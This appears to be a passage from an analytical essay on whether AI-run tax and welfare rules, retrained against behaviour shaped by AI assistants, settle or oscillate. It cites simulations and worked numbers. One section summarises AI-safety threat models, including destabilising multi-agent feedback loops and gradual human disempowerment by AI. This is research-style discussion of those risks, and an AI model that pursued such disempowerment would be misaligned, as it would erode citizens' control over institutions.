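For the first tax office, the share of false returns was 0.6 − 0.5θ at inspection rate θ, and repeated retraining settled. Suppose assistants keep taxpayers informed about inspections, and this doubles the taxpayers' response to the inspection rate, so the share becomes 0.6 − θ. An office that starts by inspecting 20% of returns then finds 40% false, then 20%, then 40%, and never settles. If the response more than doubled, the swings would grow.

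Assistants would also reduce the random error that makes real scores smoother than the theory predicts. If people's typical error in aiming for a cut-off fell from 10 points to 2, the upper limit on how much the data could change when the authority moved the cut-off would rise fivefold. A trick that would take years to spread between neighbours could reach everyone with the same assistant in a day.

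People who share an assistant may also change together for reasons unrelated to the rule. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the model behind their simulated town, every outcome changed. If one company's assistant prepared a third of a country's tax returns, an update to it might look to the tax office like a sudden change in taxpayers' behaviour. This is conjecture, since the agents in the simulated town made their own decisions rather than advising people.

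Quicker responses could help an authority, though. In the LLM Economist, the planner did badly when workers had not finished adjusting. If assistants cut the adjustment from a year to a week, an authority that revised its rule once a year would always see the full response. Assistants could also help people claim benefits they are entitled to, which makes the records more accurate. On balance, easier and more precise responses make instability more likely when the authority moves all the way to each new estimate. How far AI assistants will raise sensitivity in practice is still conjecture.

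### An authority that observes more

An authority with AI can also compare more records and catch more false ones, which should weaken the response. Suppose a household facing the same choice as the Georgian households has a 50% chance of lowering its score by lying in a new interview, if the agency does not catch it. A lower score is worth $300, a sanction costs $600 and the interview takes $50 worth of trouble. If the agency catches 10% of liars, the household gains $25 on average by requesting the interview and lying. If the agency catches 20%, the household loses $50 on average.

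Better detection also reduced faking in the lending model, but both results concern lies. In the AI Economist, the planner could see all of the workers' income, and they still gamed the timing of it.

Wider observation can also reduce stability. A more detailed rule has more weights, so a stable version can be harder to find and small organised groups can influence the rule more easily. Overall, more observation favours stability if it mainly exposes false reports, and this is one of the better supported parts of the comparison. The benefit is smaller if people can respond with real changes, such as earning their income in a different year.

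Detection and assistance may partly cancel out. If an assistant makes a false document twice as easy to produce but the authority becomes twice as likely to spot it, the number of people who try may hardly change.

### Rules written in language

An AI that governs might follow written principles and use judgement, as officials do, instead of adding up a score. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses written rules to govern simulated societies of AI agents. Each rule has a name, guidance and a priority. When several rules apply, the agents follow the one with the highest priority.

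The convergence theorem does not apply directly to written rules, because it requires a distance between any two rules and a loss curved like a bowl, and written rules come with neither. An authority could measure a distance by applying the old and new wording to the same 1,000 past cases. If 20 decisions changed, the distance would be 2%, and the authority could compare that with how much applications later changed. The comparison would provide an estimate of sensitivity but would not guarantee that retraining would converge.

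A small change in a planner's instructions can have a large effect. Karten and colleagues told their planner to explore new tax rates and then settle on the best it had found. When they left out the instruction to settle, welfare fell from 84.9% to 63.0% of the best possible level. Written rules can also fail when circumstances change. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that AI agents agreed among themselves with rules that an outside process had optimised for them, and found that the optimised rules were brittle once incentives shifted.

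Judgement may also have a steadying effect. It can blur a cut-off, so fewer people have a reason to aim just past it, and it lets people explain their circumstances in words. *PolicyMediator* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI mediators explain a government's policy to businesses and report their concerns so that later policies can be improved. A tenant could tell such a mediator that the welfare formula ignores rent, so the government would not have to infer this from a change in applications. But the tenant's assistant might learn which complaints change the policy, and all its users could then send the same ones.

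This factor could therefore push in either direction. A human inspector who believes a false story misjudges a few cases, but a single AI judge could repeat the mistake across the whole country until somebody corrected it.

### Contests over the authority's goals

In most of the models so far, the authority has a fixed goal and only its estimates change. In politics, people also disagree about the goal. Karten and colleagues tested this by letting workers vote each year on whether to keep their planner. A group of 100 workers replaced it almost every year. Each new planner reset the taxes, and welfare jumped when a good policy appeared and drifted when a poor one lasted. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third's well-being was about a quarter lower than theirs.

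Karten and colleagues suggest that voting stabilises long-run outcomes, but the frequent changes of planner and the swings in welfare indicate the opposite. Their results do show that voting can lead to good policies that a planner left in place might miss. One small language model played all the voters, so the results are weak evidence about real elections.

If each annual retraining removes a tenth of the distance between the current rule and the stable one (ρ = 0.9), about 66% of the distance remains after four years. If a new government then changes the goal, the authority starts moving towards a different rule while it is still far from the first. With a ρ of 0.5, only about 6% of the distance would remain after four years.

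Political contest therefore makes a rule less likely to become stable, though a country may prefer an unstable rule to a stable one that most people oppose. Self-government can also weaken enforcement. In *Internal vs. External*, agents that wrote their own rules were reluctant to include the enforcement that had made the optimised rules successful.

### Safety concerns and slow institutions

AI safety researchers worry both about feedback loops that do not settle and about loops that settle in a bad state. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops, cycles and chaos, among the main risks when many AI systems adapt to one another. It cites the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. An AI authority and millions of AI assistants would form such a system.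 The comparison with share trading is speculative, though, because traders could respond within a fraction of a second, while people file tax returns once a year.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could slowly lose influence even if no AI ever seizes power. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that governments will have less reason to respond to people if AI takes over most of this work. For the feedback loop, this suggests that an authority could become more stable while becoming worse for its citizens. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies, for example, a strike would barely affect it. The argument is a forecast without experimental support, and it depends on AI replacing most human labour.

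Sceptics expect institutions to slow these changes. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that people and organisations adopt new technology at their own pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Courts can also stop a system. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, which combined government data to flag possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. The legislation had been in force for about six years by then, so a court may step in only after a loop has run through several rounds.

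Slow procedure steadies a feedback loop only in some circumstances. It gives people time to finish responding before the next change, which helped the planner in the LLM Economist, but it does not weaken their response. If a tax office that overshoots revised its rate every ten years instead of every year, it would have the same swings a decade apart, unless it also made smaller changes. Legislatures often make smaller changes when they amend a law instead of replacing it, or when they phase in a new tax over several years.

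These habits might not survive if governments adopt AI in order to act faster, as they would under the proposal for "living laws". A law could preserve some of the protection, for example by limiting how much an AI may change any tax rate or benefit threshold in a year. The limit would have to be small, because when Karten and colleagues capped each change at 20 percentage points, the planner that revised its rates every eight steps still reached only 62% of the best possible welfare.
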